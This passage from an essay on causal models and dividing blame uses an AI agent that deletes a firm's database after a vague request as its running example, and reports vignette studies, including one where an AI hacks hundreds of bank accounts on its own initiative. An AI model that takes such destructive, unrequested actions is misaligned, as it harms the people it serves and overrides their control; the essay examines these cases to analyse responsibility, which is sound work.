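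Now replace A with a variable X, which is 1 if both agents do the same thing and 0 if they do different things. X and D together determine A, so we can write the equation for the customer records without A. B is 1 exactly when X and D have the same value. X and D are both actually 1. If we change D to 0 and keep X fixed, B becomes 0. The command that deleted the archive is now a but-for cause of the loss of the customer records. Hall calls this kind of result "plainly silly" and thinks it is still silly if we say it holds only relative to a model.

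Halpern agrees that badly chosen variables give unreasonable answers, but he denies that this verdict is unreasonable in every story. Suppose pollsters want to record which party Betty and Edward prefer. In one story, Alice asks Betty, David asks Edward, and both report a preference for the Democrats. David's report does not affect what the pollsters record for Betty. In another story, nobody asks Betty. Xavier talks to Carol, who knows only that Betty and Edward prefer the same party, and the pollsters combine this with David's report to conclude that Betty prefers the Democrats. Here David's report is a cause of Betty's record, and the model with X and D describes the case well. The case of the two agents would have the same structure if a script were programmed to do to the customer records whatever the second agent did to the archive.

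Halpern is right about the second story, but his answer concedes much to Hall. The firm has either such a script or two separate agents, and engineers can tell which by blocking the second agent's command in a test. If the firm still loses the customer records, the prediction from the model with X and D is false.

Letting X depend on D does not save it. If the second agent holds back, the agents no longer do the same thing, so X becomes 0 and the equation correctly predicts that the customer records are lost. But the modified definition still lets us hold X at 1 while removing the second agent's command, and the silly verdict returns. To keep "the agents do the same thing" true while stopping the second agent, we would have to stop the first one as well. The model fails because X and D are not distinct in the way that different variables have to be.

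Hall's example gives good reason to reject some models, but it doesn't help much with the developer and the deployer, whose variables are distinct and whose equations pass every test.

### One apt model or all of them?

We can try to decide whether an event is a cause independently of any particular model by considering every apt model, meaning every model suitable for judging what caused what. McDonald describes two ways to do this. On the usual view, an event is a cause if it is a cause in at least one apt model. Hall instead requires it to be a cause in all of them.

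McDonald regards it as a matter of convention whether something must count as a cause in just one apt model or in all of them, because a theory of aptness can be adjusted to fit either rule. If one model is enough, the theory must exclude every model in which something is wrongly counted as a cause. If all apt models must agree, it must exclude every model in which a real cause is left out, since one such model would be enough to rule that cause out.

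The story of the rocks shows the second burden. Suzy's throw is only part of a cause in the three-variable model, so Hall needs a reason to call that model inapt. The usual view can keep the model and rely on the five-variable one to make her throw a cause. In the case of the bodyguard's antidote, the usual view has to exclude a model instead, because the antidote has a share in the victim's survival in the simple model. Hall can point to a richer model in which the antidote has no role.

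If every model discussed earlier were apt, it would matter a great deal to the suppliers whose agents delete the records at the same moment whether a command has to be a cause in one apt model or in all of them. Adding one variable makes the first agent's command the only cause, and adding its counterpart instead makes the second agent's command the only cause. If one apt model is enough, both commands are causes, and neither supplier can clear its agent by adding a variable. If a command has to be a cause in every apt model, neither command is a cause by itself, and each supplier can clear its agent by producing one favourable model.

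### Which variables a model must include

Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer require an apt model to include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation. In *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, McDonald objects that this leaves us to decide by intuition which structure is essential, and proposes a more precise condition.

The answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of intermediate step. Suppose only Suzy throws a rock, and it hits the window and breaks it. If we add a variable for the hit, it replaces the throw in the equation for the window. McDonald calls such a variable fully mediating. Leaving it out does no harm, and every model has to leave out countless steps like it.

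Blanchard and Schaffer add a different kind of variable to the bodyguard's case, for whether the antidote neutralises any poison. The poison affects this variable but also still appears in the equation for survival. McDonald calls such a variable partially mediating. The proposed condition, *Evident Mediation*, requires a model to include every event that would partially mediate between two of its variables, as long as the model would still be accurate with that event added.

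The test for whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle holds fixed that Billy's rock does not hit an intact bottle, a fact that itself depends on her throw. If the modeller leaves that fact out of the model, the test can't hold it fixed.

McDonald's condition rules out the simple model of two agents in a race because that model omits a partial mediator between the first agent's command and the loss, namely whether the second agent's command deletes anything. When the agents act at the same moment and the system treats them alike, the condition also prevents either supplier from clearing only its own agent. Each supplier wanted to add only one of the two variables, which each represent deletion through one agent. But either both variables represent something separate in the system or neither does. If both do, the condition requires both, and each command is a cause by itself. If neither does,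 neither belongs in the model, and the two commands together are the cause.

An investigator can never be sure of having found every partially mediating event, but better logs can reduce that uncertainty. A more serious limit is that McDonald does not offer the condition as a solution to the problem of omissions. It does not help an investigator decide whether the cloud host's failure to delay the deletion should count.

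### Verdicts that survive simplification

In *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021), Gallow looks for stability in the theory of causation itself, by requiring every verdict, positive or negative, to stay the same when we remove an inessential variable. McDonald explains that a variable counts as inessential mainly because it fully mediates between others.

For example, if we leave the deletion command out of the causal model, the equation for the loss becomes L = R and M and P and not G. An invariant theory must give the same verdicts as before on the request (R), the AI model (M), the access (P) and the missing gate (not G).

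Gallow starts from a narrower relation called production. One event produces another if an uninterrupted process carries non-inertial states from the first to the second. An inertial state is, roughly, one that a thing stays in when nothing disturbs it. Lighting a fuse produces an explosion in this sense, because each stretch of the fuse burns in turn.

Whether one event produces another can depend on which steps the model includes. Suppose an agent switches off a gate, so the gate doesn't block a deletion and the firm loses its data. Not blocking anything is plausibly the gate's inertial state, so a model that includes this step contains an interruption. Removing the step removes the interruption, because switching off the gate then leads straight to the loss. Gallow therefore treats causation as a generalisation of production that doesn't vary in this way. If switching off the gate counts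 as a cause in the shorter model, it must also count as one in the longer model.

One drawback is that somebody must decide which states are inertial. McDonald treats this as adding norms to the theory, and would rather avoid them. The decision is easy for a fuse but hard for an AI model that usually acts on unclear requests. Acting could be the model's inertial state or a departure from it, and the developer and the deployer will disagree about which.

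Invariance also helps only when we start with a good model and simplify it. McDonald notes that Gallow does not say how to check a model that lacked a partially mediating variable from the start. If an investigator never recorded which of two commands ran first, the verdict may stay the same under every simplification and still be wrong.

Other philosophers continue to offer alternatives. Andreas and Günther argue in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts* that their theory fits people's causal judgments better than Gallow's, which they call its strongest competitor. Papineau (2025) starts by asking what causation must be like for scientists to infer causes from probabilities, then extends the answer to single cases.

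### Causes relative to a modal profile

According to McDonald's causal relativism, accurate models can disagree because causation is a relation between a cause, an effect and a modal profile. Both verdicts about the Prince's biscuits are therefore true, each relative to what we hold fixed. The claim that eating them made the plant wilt is incomplete unless we say what we hold fixed.

McDonald distinguishes objectivity from realism. In this usage, a subject is objective if its questions have determinate answers, and realism about a subject is the view that those answers do not depend on our minds or language. Under causal relativism, causation is not objective, because "What caused the loss?" has no determinate answer until someone supplies a modal profile. But causal relativism is still a realist view, because once we have chosen a profile, the world determines what caused what. Halpern and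 Hitchcock give up realism about actual causation, since on their account an office's policy on pens can help determine what caused a problem.

A party to a dispute could still choose whichever profile suits it. McDonald answers that some profiles are more useful than others. People prefer causal claims that they can apply to new situations without tracking peculiar local facts. By this standard, a finding that depends on the firm having only one engineer is less useful than one that would hold at most firms.

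That is good advice for preventing the next loss. It is less useful in a dispute about liability, because peculiar local facts, such as what this developer promised this customer, may be what the parties need to settle. McDonald could accept this, since under causal relativism the choice of profile depends on practical interests. But the developer and the deployer would then have to argue about those interests, and the theory doesn't determine whose should prevail.

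### Why not build one complete model?

One could argue that causes only appear to depend on the model because the models we use are small. A complete model would represent every way things could have gone, so nobody would have to choose what to hold fixed. On this view, its verdicts would be the true ones, and small models would approximate it.

McDonald's first reply uses the gas cylinder example mentioned earlier, from Daniel Hausman, Reuben Stern and Naftali Weinberger (2014). The cylinder sits in a water bath that keeps the gas at a constant temperature. A weight rests on a plunger, which can be locked in one of three positions or left free to move.

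| Plunger | What determines the volume? | What determines the pressure? | What does the weight affect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | The plunger's position | Temperature and volume | Nothing in the gas |
| Free | Pressure and temperature | The weight | The pressure, and through it the volume and the plunger's position |

An ordinary intervention sets one variable and lets the effects spread through the remaining equations. Unlocking the plunger changes the equations themselves, including which variables depend on which. Hausman, Stern and Weinberger conclude that no single causal graph can represent the cylinder, and McDonald extends this to models made of equations.

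Software can behave the same way. If an administrator fixes a limit on how many commands an agent may run, the limit determines the number of commands, but if the system adjusts the limit automatically to demand, the number of commands determines the limit.

A defender of the complete model might write equations with a separate clause for each setting. The equations for pressure and volume would then each include the other variable, but McDonald's models require equations that can be solved in one fixed order. The cylinder therefore rules out a complete model of the standard kind, though a more flexible kind might still represent it.

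McDonald's second reply applies to any kind of model. A model that represented every possibility would run into the problem of the parked car and the pandemic, and the firm's list of causes would include nearly everything that had ever happened near enough to affect it. Someone would have to leave possibilities out to get a usable list, and they could not use the complete model to decide which.

### Variables for a purpose

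James Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) treats the choice of variables as a question of means and ends. Some variables serve our goal of finding and using causal relations better than others. We can defend choosing those variables without claiming that the world itself determines a single correct set.

One of Woodward's conditions, which McDonald calls independent manipulability, is that any value of one variable must be possible with any values of the others. McDonald discusses a lever that sends a train down one of two tracks, both of which lead to the station. Pulling the lever doesn't seem to cause the train's arrival. But suppose a model has one variable for whether the left track is occupied and another for whether the right track is. Someone pulls the lever, and the train takes the right track. If we hold the left track empty and imagine that nobody pulled the lever,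 the train is on neither track and never arrives, so pulling the lever counts as a cause.

If there is only one train, Woodward's condition excludes this model because the train cannot be on both tracks at once. We then need a single variable for which track the train takes, and with that variable, pulling the lever is no longer a cause. The same correction applies to a router that sends a deletion command through one of two servers when either would have delivered it to the database. McDonald adds that the condition itself depends on what could have happened, since with a second train both tracks could be occupied.

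People's purposes differ, which limits how far Woodward's approach can settle a dispute. A developer deciding what to retrain needs a variable for how the AI model handles unclear requests, while a deployer reviewing its security needs variables for access and gates. Woodward can reply that some faults matter whatever the purpose. Hall's X is a poor variable for everyone, as is "reviewed" when it could mean a glance or a careful look. This reply is convincing, but it rules out only bad variables, and all six variables in the original model of the database deletion are good.

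### Two accurate models of one loss

Suppose the developer and the deployer each submit a causal model of the original loss. The developer takes its AI model's readiness to act as given, and the deployer takes the access and the missing gate as given, so neither lists its own conduct as a cause. The equations in both causal models are true of the firm.

| Position | Answer to the two parties | What they still have to argue about |
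|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Hitchcock | Each list is correct in its own model | Whether each can justify its choice of background |
| One apt model is enough | All five conditions are causes, and both lists are incomplete | Whether either model is inapt |
| All apt models that include the event must agree | The same five causes, because each is a but-for cause wherever it appears | Whether an apt model could leave the event out |
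| Gallow | Removing inessential steps must not change either list | Which states were inertial |
| McDonald's relativism | Both lists are correct once each party states what it held fixed | Which modal profile suits the dispute |
| Woodward | Each list may suit a different purpose | What the finding is for |

The positions disagree about whether the two lists are complete, but the lists don't contradict each other under any of them. The developer's causal model treats the AI model's readiness to act as fixed, so it cannot support the claim that this readiness did not cause the loss. The developer may say that the deployer's decisions caused the loss, given how the AI model behaves, and the deployer may say that the AI model's behaviour caused it, given how the deployer had set up its systems. Either party goes wrong only if it drops its condition and concludes that the other was solely to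 blame.

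## How does a causal verdict become a share of blame?

An event either is an actual cause or it isn't, but people arguing about a loss usually want to know how much of it to attribute to each party. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for an event that is not a cause and 1/(k+1) for a cause, where k is the smallest number of other changes we must make before the outcome depends on that event.

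Suppose Mr B beats Mr G by 6 votes to 5. Any one of Mr B's voters could have reversed the result by switching, so k is 0 and each of the six has degree 1. If Mr B wins 11–0, five of his voters would have to switch before a sixth could decide the election, so k is 5 and each of the eleven has degree 1/6. If he wins 1001–0, each voter's degree is 1/501.

These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. The degrees of the six voters in the close election add up to 6, and those of the five causes of the deleted database add up to 5. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. The measure also gives low degrees to those who contribute to a harm that was bound to happen. If ten agents each send a command that would have destroyed the records by itself, each command has degree 1/10.

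Chockler and Halpern use an older definition of cause. For the modified definition, *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans* (Alechina, Halpern and Logan, 2017) uses a score of 1/k, where k is the number of events in the cause plus the number of variables the test holds fixed. The voters' scores stay the same, but a score changes in the case of the two agents racing to delete the records. In the model that records which command deleted them, the first agent's command scores 1 on the older measure but 1/2 on the newer one, because the test must hold one variable fixed. The second agent's command scores 0 on both.

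### One agent or two?

When two agents delete the records at the same moment and either command would have been enough, each command has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If one developer supplied both agents, an investigator might instead represent them with a single variable, "the developer's agents issue the deletion". The loss depends only on that variable, so the variable has degree 1. The developer would therefore prefer a model that lists its agents separately, while the firm that lost its data would prefer the single variable.

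We could avoid this by scoring parties instead of events. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a version whose numerator is the number of a party's own actions in the cause. A developer that supplied both agents then scores 2/2, while two separate suppliers score 1/2 each.

Grouping still matters when the suppliers contribute unequally. If one supplier runs three of the agents and another runs one, and any one of the four commands would have been enough, the suppliers' scores are 3/4 and 1/4. If the investigator merges the first supplier's agents into one variable, each supplier's score is 1/2.

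The same paper describes another odd result. An assassin poisons a victim's water, and would have poisoned it later if he had not already done so. His degree of responsibility is 1/2, but it would have been 1 if he had planned to try only once. An AI agent that deletes the records, then checks later and deletes them if they are still there, would also get 1/2 instead of 1 because of its back-up plan. The paper proposes leaving a party's own back-up actions out of the count, which gives the assassin 1 in both cases.

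The values a variable can take also affect the score. Halpern imagines two voters, one with a block of 8 votes and one with a block of 3, who both support Mr B. If neither can split a block, the smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of 0, because the larger block decides the result. If they can split their blocks, the smaller voter has 1/2 on the 2005 definition, since the larger voter might have split 4–4. The smaller voter would still have 1/2 if they had one vote and the larger voter had a thousand. Halpern suggests we could instead count how many of the larger voter's possible changes would make the smaller voter decisive. In the original example, three out of eight would, giving a score of 3/8.

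### Averaging over what a party knew

Degree of blame accounts for a party's uncertainty before it acted. We list the combinations of causal model and context that the party considered possible, work out its degree of responsibility in each, and average the results, weighted by the probability the party gave each one.

Suppose the deployer was certain that someone would eventually type a vague request, but was 90% sure that the AI model would ask what the user meant. Granting production access has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the model doesn't ask and 0 if it does, so the deployer's degree of blame is 0.1. If the developer's documentation plainly warned that the model acts without asking, we might instead use the beliefs the deployer would have had after reading it, which would bring the degree of blame close to 1.

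The degree of blame also depends on whether we use beliefs from before or after the harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a farmer, Joe, whose insecticide raises his neighbour Glenn's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. Before Joe sprays, there is a one in ten chance that spraying will make the difference. Once Glenn has a cold, the chance that it did is one in three, so Joe's degree of blame rises from 1/10 to 1/3, although he has done nothing more. If a cold costs Glenn $300, the later figure suggests damages of $100, whereas the expected cost beforehand was $30. Some legal theories have used the beliefs from before the harm, and others have used those from after it.

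An investigator with incomplete evidence can use the same method by averaging over several causal models. If the logs have no timestamps, the investigator may consider it equally likely that the two deletion commands arrived together or that the first agent's command arrived first. The second agent's command has degree 1/2 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected degree is 1/4.

Averaging cannot settle the choice of variables, though. Suppose one model lists the developer's two agents separately and another merges them. The average for each agent might be 3/4, but only if we assign a probability of one half to the two agents "really" being one, and we could not check that probability against any log.

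### Shares that add up to one

A voter who decides an election 1–0 and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 result both have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern note that the second voter might reasonably object that many other people voted the same way. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain or cost, accounts for that objection. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) uses it to divide a group's blame among its members.

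To calculate each party's share of blame, we imagine the parties joining a group one at a time, in every possible order. Each time a party joins, we record how much it adds to the group's ability to prevent the harm. Its share is the average of these amounts over all the orders. In the 100–99 election, the first winning voter to join can reverse the result alone, so the rest add nothing. Each of the hundred winning voters comes first equally often, so each gets 1/100 of the blame.

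Friedenberg and Halpern defend the Shapley value as the only method that satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the blame of the whole group, and renaming the parties must make no difference. If a party contributes at least as much to every possible group in one case as in another, its share must be at least as large in the first case.

Suppose the user, the AI and the deployer were each necessary for the loss of the database, so any one of them could have prevented it. The first party to join adds everything, and each party is first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3 of the blame. Now suppose an investigator splits the AI into the language model, which acted on an unclear request, and the surrounding software, which passed on the command without checking it. If a change to either would have saved the data, there are four necessary parties and each gets 1/4.

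| Party | Shapley value, AI undivided | Shapley value, AI split | Degree of responsibility, AI undivided | Degree of responsibility, AI split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| AI | 1/3 | 1/2 (two parts with 1/4 each) | 1 | 1 for each part |
| Deployer | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |

The user's share falls by a quarter even though the user did the same thing. Since the shares must add up to one, adding a necessary party shrinks everyone else's. The user could cut their share to 1/5 by getting the investigator to also split the deployer's conduct into granting access and not installing a gate. Degree of responsibility avoids this only because it doesn't divide blame into shares.

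Friedenberg and Halpern apply the method to agents who each take one action, so one might count a product from a single company as one agent. But one company may have trained the language model and another written the software around it. These companies would ordinarily count as separate parties, so the user's share would depend on a supply contract that the user has probably never seen. We could first divide the blame among the user, the AI side and the deployer, and then divide it within each side. That would keep the user's share at 1/3, but someone would still have to decide what the sides are.

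Friedenberg and Halpern also discuss the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that collective responsibility cannot always be divided. Cooper compared it to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a fixed amount contributed by each. The database deletion seems to fit this view, because each of its causes would have been harmless without the others.

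### Foresight and cost

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness compares what a party did with each alternative it had:

blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much more likely the party thought the harm was under its action than under the alternative. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost than the action. Either quantity counts as 0 if it would be negative. N is a number larger than any of the costs, and a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. We calculate this for every alternative and take the highest result.

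Suppose the deployer thought that a confirmation gate would reduce the chance of losing the records within a year from 30% to 5%, so δ is 0.25. If the gate would have cost 20 units, the deployer's blameworthiness is 0.2 when N is 100 and 0.05 when N is 25. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the right weight for cost is somewhat subjective.

Several of the other inputs depend on how the investigator sets up the variables:

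- **The alternatives.** Suppose a simpler gate, covering only large deletions, would have cut the risk to 10% at a cost of 2 units. With N at 25, including it raises the deployer's blameworthiness from 0.05 to about 0.18. If the range contains only "full gate" and "no gate", the simpler gate never enters the calculation.
- **The costs.** Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that the modeller partly decides which variables count as costs. If the investigator leaves out the delays that a gate would cause, the gate looks cheaper and the deployer looks worse.
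- **The harm.** The chance of losing the records on one particular Tuesday is far smaller than the chance of losing them at some point in the year, so a narrow description of the harm makes δ very small.

Blame also depends on whether agents are judged individually or as a group. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe fishermen who all overfish until the stocks collapse. Each expected the others to overfish anyway, so each has low blameworthiness, but the group's score is close to 1. Similarly, if two suppliers were each certain that the other's agent would delete the records, each has a score of 0. Friedenberg and Halpern address this by considering how difficult it would have been for the group to coordinate, then dividing the group's blame among its members. Under their approach, the suppliers would be blamed if they could easily have agreed on a shared safeguard.

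Even what a party intended can depend on the choice of variables. In a version of the trolley problem, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man. The collision kills him and stops the trolley before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention implies that the person intended to hit the man but not to kill him. The same definition implies that the person intended the death if the model has only a variable for the death.

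The same question could arise about an agent that deletes customer records to free disk space. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of intention for such systems. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention, whether the agent intended the firm's loss could depend on whether "the files are removed" and "the firm loses its records" are separate variables in the causal model.

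### Does blame need a causal model?

One could object that this accounting of causes matters little because moral blame depends on what people knew and had a duty to do. The formula for blameworthiness partly supports this objection because it uses only beliefs and costs from before the act, not what actually caused the harm. A deployer that runs an agent without a gate is just as careless when nothing goes wrong.

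Psychological evidence only partly supports the objection. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite Fiery Cushman's finding that people judge how wrong an act is largely by the person's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they judge whether the person deserves punishment.

A further reply is that nobody assesses a party who is missing from the model. For example, the original model of the loss has no variable for the manager whose deadline led the deployer to skip the gate. The manager therefore gets no blameworthiness score, rather than a score of 0, and nobody works out what the manager expected or what a later deadline would have cost.

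This reply is convincing when an inquiry begins by looking for causes. It is weaker when the inquiry begins with duties, because an auditor who checks every contract and security rule might find the manager without any causal model. The objection is also stronger once everyone relevant is on the list, because whether the user's share is 1/3 or 1/4 is no evidence of whether the user knew that the agent might guess. The exact fraction matters mainly when somebody has to act on it, such as a jury dividing damages by percentage, or when an automated tool ranks the parts of a system by their scores.

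## Whom do people pick as the cause when an AI is involved?

Most people who judge an AI failure hear a story about it and pick a cause from among the characters, without drawing up a causal model. Psychologists study these choices by giving participants vignettes, which are short invented stories, and asking them to rate the characters. By changing a detail of the story, researchers can see what affects the ratings.

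In the best-known vignette, from a 2008 paper by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, a professor and an administrative assistant take the last two pens, but only the professor breaks a rule by doing so. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the statement that the professor caused the receptionist's problem 5.2 on average, and the same statement about the assistant 2.8.

Breaking a rule therefore makes a person look like more of a cause, as the normality ordering would predict. *Causal superseding* (Kominsky, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) found that it also makes other people look like less of one. In one experiment, Billy and Suzy log on to a central computer at the same moment, and this unexpectedly deletes some emails. Suzy does the same thing in every version. Participants rated her causal role at 4.12 out of 7 when Billy had permission to log on, but at 2.13 when he did not. Her rating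 also fell in the versions where the emails contained viruses and losing them was good, so participants were not just trying to excuse her.

Kominsky and colleagues suggest that Billy's breach makes people imagine him keeping to the rule, in which case Suzy's log-on would have deleted nothing. If so, his breach should not lower her rating when her act alone would have been enough. They tested this with a motion detector. Billy's breach lowered Suzy's rating from 4.11 to 2.46 when it took two people to set off the detector, but hardly changed it (4.62 and 4.53) when one was enough. *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment* (Gill, Kominsky and colleagues, 2022) reports further evidence, from studies with 4,000 participants, that the effect of one factor's norm violation depends on the other's. If two AI agents each send a command that alone would have deleted the records,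 the supplier of one may gain little by pointing out that the other broke the rules.

### A vague request and a hacked bank

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, used a story similar to that of the deleted database. Henry Brown asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out on its own that it can do so by hacking hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much Henry and the AI each caused the outcome, how much each was to blame, and how well each could have foreseen it. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without Henry and without the AI. Each rating had its own scale, so a higher score for one character did not force a lower score for the other.

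In Study 1, 50 participants rated the AI's causality at 80.4 and the user's at 42.2. Their blame ratings were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for the user. The AI acted last, broke a norm and chose the hack, while the user, Henry, made an innocent request. When participants explained their ratings, they mentioned intent and foresight most often (26% of responses), followed by autonomy (20%) and broken norms (18%).

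Study 2 varied how much the AI decided for itself.

| Who decided what | User's causality | AI's causality |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to hack the bank | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| The user asked for money and the AI chose to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| The AI chose both to seek money and to hack | 48.0 | 78.1 |

When the user chose the means, the order reversed, and participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI as a cause, although the AI still acted last. They thought the losses were about equally unlikely without the user (24.0) and without the AI (21.8), so in effect they treated both as but-for causes. Letting the AI choose the goal as well as the means made no significant difference.

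In Study 3, the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. Comparing the ratings with Study 2's shows how people judge a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Causality if human | Causality if AI |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hack | 82.0 | 56.3 |
| Carries out a hack that the other ordered | 84.4 | 62.2 |
| Asks only for money | 50.9 | 27.4 |
| Decides to hack and does so | 92.7 | 79.5 |

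The human scores higher in every row. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less autonomous, so a person who follows an order seems freer to refuse it than an AI does. If they are right, people would see a hurried administrator who guessed which database to delete as more of a cause than an AI agent that made the same guess.

### Adding a developer and splitting the AI

Carro and Lagnado's last two studies changed the list of candidates. The table shows the versions in which the user asked only for money.

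| Candidates | User's causality | Other causality ratings |
|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 50.9 | AI 79.5 |
| User, AI and developer | 38.1 | AI 73.3, developer 81.8 |
| User, language model and agentic tool | 25.0 | Language model 68.7, tool 78.4 |

In each version, the AI hacks the same bank after the same request. Adding the developer significantly lowered the user's causality rating but not the AI's. Splitting the AI into a language model that plans and a tool that acts halved the user's rating. Carro and Lagnado also report that the split lowered the AI's rating from 79.5 to 68.7, but 68.7 is the language model's score, and the average of the two parts is about 73.5. When the user had ordered the hack, neither change affected his rating much, and it stayed between 82 and 89.

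These results are close to a test of variable choice. The Shapley value also gives the user a smaller share when an investigator splits the AI into several variables, but it has to, because its shares add up to one. Carro and Lagnado's participants did not face that constraint, so they could have judged the user the same as before.

The developer study is the less convincing of the two because its developer had skipped safety evaluations that, according to experts, could have anticipated the failure. Given superseding, that fault alone would lead us to expect a lower rating for the user, Henry. In the vignette, Henry also went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have raised his rating. And although only the fall in Henry's rating was significant, the analysis did not show that his rating fell more than the AI's.

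The vignette with only a user and an AI also includes Henry's explanation that he wanted the money for a political campaign. This detail is missing from the versions with a developer or a split AI, and from Study 1, where the user's rating was 42.2. Compared with that rating, adding the developer lowers the user's rating by only 4 points, which could easily be chance. Splitting the AI lowers it by 17, which is too much to put down to chance.

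The split is therefore better evidence that the list itself matters, but it also gives participants new information. They learn that one component turned the request into steps and directed another to carry them out, which may make the AI's part seem more deliberate. Each study also recruited its own participants instead of randomly assigning people to a short or long list. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the whole story, including the developer's lapse, and vary only which characters they rate.

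### Taking the AI off the list

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that design. Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 mock jurors two scenarios each, from a set of four that included an AI deleting business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the deployer and the AI. Nguyen and colleagues then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again for the same scenarios.

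About 36% of the jurors assigned the AI some fault in at least one scenario. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault for the deleted data because it had not checked with anyone first, and gave its company no separate blame. Another thought the AI could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed it.

Three jurors began with identical figures for a scenario about a leaked manuscript, but they did different things with the AI's 15%.

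| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror 167, without the AI | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Juror 99, without the AI | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror 33, without the AI | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Juror 167 moved the AI's whole share of the fault to the deployer. Juror 99 increased the other three shares in proportion. Juror 33 raised the victim's and the user's shares so much that the deployer's share fell, although nothing in the story had changed in the deployer's favour.

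In 73% of the responses that had given the AI some fault, part of that fault moved to the victim or the user. That figure includes people like Juror 99, whose shares for the remaining candidates had to grow because the total was fixed. After allowing for proportional scaling, the figure is 27%, which is a better measure of how far removing a candidate changed people's view of the rest. But no group divided the fault twice with the AI still listed, so some of the movement may be ordinary inconsistency between people's first and second answers.

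Nguyen and colleagues also chose which variables to include in their experiment. They list a deployer but no developer, on the grounds that the two can settle their shares by contract. A juror therefore could not record the opinion that the developer had trained the AI badly but the deployer had done nothing wrong.

### Drivers and their automated cars

Researchers have studied blame for automated cars for longer, and their results conflict. Awad and Levine (2020) described a car with a main driver and a second driver who should correct the first one's mistakes. Each driver could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake that killed a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine.

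Part of this result again comes from who else is listed as a possible cause. When both drivers were machines, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility was 68 out of 100. It fell to 57.2 when the second driver was human and to 53.4 when the main driver was human, although the car did the same thing. Awad and Levine repeated the comparison between human and machine with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The human still received more blame, but by only 2.6 points, compared with about 17 in the first study.

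Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found instead that people blamed machine drivers more than human drivers across different situations. Carro and Lagnado group a 2025 study by Mei and colleagues with this finding. Judges may also be suspicious of machines. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found that judges treated identical injuries as more serious when an autonomous vehicle had caused them.

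Nguyen and colleagues note that the direction depends on the comparison, since Awad and Levine's result concerns a human and a machine that share control and both err. It also matters whether participants can blame anyone else. *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles* describes a study in which 396 people rated the user, the pedestrian, the vehicle, the manufacturer and the government. For fully autonomous vehicles, they gave the user little blame and the manufacturer and the government a lot, which a study that offered only a driver and a car would have missed.

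### A mistake, or a good place to intervene?

Knobe describes two ways to understand such results. People may be trying to judge causes as a scientist would, with their moral views interfering. Or moral considerations may be part of causal judgment itself. The second reading makes sense if people pick a cause in order to find something to change. Enforcing the existing rule on professors would have left the receptionist a pen, whereas stopping the assistant would have required a new rule. *Two types of typicality* supports another interpretation, in which "caused" in ordinary speech means something close to "is responsible for". Participants who rate the professor higher may then be soundly judging responsibility, which the but-for test does not measure.

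Carro and Lagnado's participants also estimated how likely the losses would have been without the user, which helps somewhat in judging whether rating him lower is a mistake or reasonable. The average estimate was 41.0 when only the user and the AI were listed, and it rose to 57.4 when participants learned that the developer had skipped its evaluations. If an untested AI might well have hacked the bank for somebody else, changing Henry's request would have done less to prevent the losses, so it is reasonable to rate him lower.

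Splitting the AI had no such effect. The estimate was then 31.4, so participants thought the losses depended on Henry at least as much as before, yet they halved his causality rating. A better-worded request would have prevented the hack just as well whether the AI had one part or two, so halving Henry's rating looks like a mistake if the ratings are meant to show where to intervene.

People may blame drivers for deciding to rely on the car, a choice they could have made differently even if they could not have braked in time. This could explain why participants in TU Delft's *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* mainly blamed the driver even though they recognised that the driver was less able to avoid the crash. Without that explanation, the blame looks mistaken for a similar reason. Zhai's *Not in Control, but Liable* found that people hold the users of driverless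 cars responsible because they expect them to foresee what might follow from using one, not because they think the users control the driving.

It is harder to say whether people are right to rate a human above an AI for the same act. Blame may deter a person from hacking a bank again, but it is less clear that it would deter an AI. Retraining the AI, though, could change what it does for millions of users at once. Someone who wanted to prevent the next hack would therefore look to the developer, but the developer was not an option for the participants who compared Henry with the AI in the role-swap study.

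## What choices are built into automated failure attribution?

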